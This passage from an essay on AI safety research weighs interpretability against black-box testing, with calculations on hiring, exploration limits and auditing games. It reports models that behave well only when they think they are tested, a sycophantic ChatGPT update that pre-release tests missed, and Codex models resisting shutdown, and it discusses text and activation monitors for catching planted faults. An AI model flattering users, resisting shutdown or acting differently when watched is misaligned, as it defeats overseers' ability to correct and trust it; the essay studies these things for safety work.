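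Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose survey the previous section described, want researchers to begin by stating the problem clearly. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, the applicant may want to know what to change, while a regulator may want to know whether the model used nationality. An explanation that helps the applicant could be useless to the regulator. Researchers can't properly test an explanation until they decide which problem it should solve.

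Strict standards could discourage work whose use nobody can foresee. The 2021 study that later made fact editing possible would have failed most of the checklist. Orgad and colleagues say they don't expect all research to produce immediate actions, but busy reviewers might apply the checklist to every paper. It would be safer to require all six steps only when a paper claims practical value. The fifth step is also easier for companies, which have the largest models and the most realistic data.

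### Putting the effort elsewhere

Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability researchers are used to scepticism and even dismissal, although the field's successes are becoming more common. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, one sceptic called the team's change of direction entirely foreseeable. This sceptic had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research problems, but had included systemic safety, roughly the use of AI to strengthen society's defences. The sceptic blames the long dominance of mechanistic interpretability partly on admiration for its leading figures.

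A lot of evidence supports the sceptics. Prompting beat every interpretability tool at steering in AxBench, unusual prompting methods did best in AuditBench, and ordinary fine-tuning repaired most of the faults that researchers tried to correct. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators answered their main questions from text. A company that can afford one more safety researcher might reasonably hire someone who writes better tests or secures its servers.

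The choice between hiring another tester and hiring an interpretability researcher should depend on what each would add, which can differ from the average. Suppose ten testers find 50 faults a year, but the tenth adds only two. An interpretability researcher who found three faults that the testers missed would be a better hire than the tenth tester, even though the testers average five each. This argument supports a small interpretability team more than a large one, because the tenth interpretability researcher may also add little. It also depends on the researcher finding faults that the testers miss, which published audits have rarely shown.

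### Is partial understanding enough?

Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that networks have legible structure that drives most of their important behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They are willing to use the legible structure and ignore the rest or limit its effects. Cammarata expects the details to matter more. He thinks the components that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have fine structure that researchers will miss if they look only for "deception".

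Auditing games could provide evidence for either view. There would be less need for a complete explanation of the model if auditors found nearly all the faults planted by outsiders, even when those faults were unlike any the auditors had used to develop their tools. There would be more need for one if the faults they missed were repeatedly in parts of the model that their explanations left out. Amodei's 2027 target of reliably detecting most problems would require a known detection rate, but not a complete explanation.

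The best evidence for Cammarata's programme would be successful predictions. Researchers could use a map of the neurons to predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar prompts, or to having a particular combination of neurons switched off. Their predictions would have to be more accurate than those of people who had studied only the model's outputs. Labelling a larger share of neurons would be weaker evidence, especially if the labels came from small samples. If one neuron in 1,000 had a dangerous role, a random sample of 500 neurons would include none of the dangerous ones about 61% of the time.

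### Can researchers predict what will be useful?

A two-week limit on exploration makes sense only if good ideas usually show some promise within two weeks. Suppose one idea in ten is good and it takes 20 weeks to find out for certain. A researcher who spends 20 weeks on every idea can try 26 in ten years, of which 2.6 will be good on average.

Now suppose the researcher checks each idea after two weeks and continues only if it looks promising. Good ideas pass the check with probability $q$, and bad ones pass 10% of the time. The average number of successes per week is

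$$\frac{0.1q}{2 + 18\,(0.1q + 0.09)}$$

The numerator is the chance that an idea is good and passes the check. The denominator is the average time spent on an idea, counting two weeks for every idea and another 18 weeks for each one that passes.

If good ideas pass the check 60% of the time, the researcher will have about 6.6 successes in ten years, compared with 2.6 without it. If good ideas look no more promising than bad ones and pass only 10% of the time, the number falls to about 1.4. The check breaks even when good ideas pass about 20% of the time. This calculation treats all successes as equally valuable, whereas Richard's argument is about the few that matter most. If those look least promising at first, the check could increase the number of successes and still make the research less valuable.

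A research team could find out by continuing a random selection of the projects that failed the check. If some of them later produced important results, the limit would be too strict. If almost none did, Google DeepMind's advice would look sound. The answer could take years, and such a small sample might miss the rarest breakthroughs. A quicker but less reliable approach would be to trace which of the tools companies already use began as work with no stated purpose.

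### Will black-box methods keep working?

The case for interpretability depends partly on how well the alternatives work. In *How We Measure Alignment*, OpenAI describes three approaches that rely mainly on behaviour: running fixed tests, observing models in training and real use, and having AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. In one study, models that often reasoned about how someone would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Many people would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Models that scored better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative.

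OpenAI also warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Testers will have to keep making their scenarios more realistic, and it isn't clear how long they can do so. Written reasoning reveals less than it used to, which is another reason for doubt.

Black-box testing already misses some faults. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem, which became apparent only when users reported it. This shows that the tests were inadequate, but not that an interpretability tool would have caught the flattery or that a better behavioural test would have missed it.

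A fix based on black-box evidence may also fail on other models. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction that had worked on Gemini. Google DeepMind's researchers could only speculate about why, because they had no access to the models' weights.

Repeating the same comparison on each new generation of models would provide better evidence. Developers could plant similar faults in each generation, set a text monitor and an activation monitor to the same false-alarm rate, and record how many faults each catches. If the text monitor's detection rate fell from 90% to 60% while the activation monitor's stayed at 80%, companies would have a strong reason to invest in white-box monitoring. If the text monitor stayed at 90%, the sceptics would have the better argument, at least for those faults. If both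 rates fell, a company would need better security and tighter limits on what its models can do.
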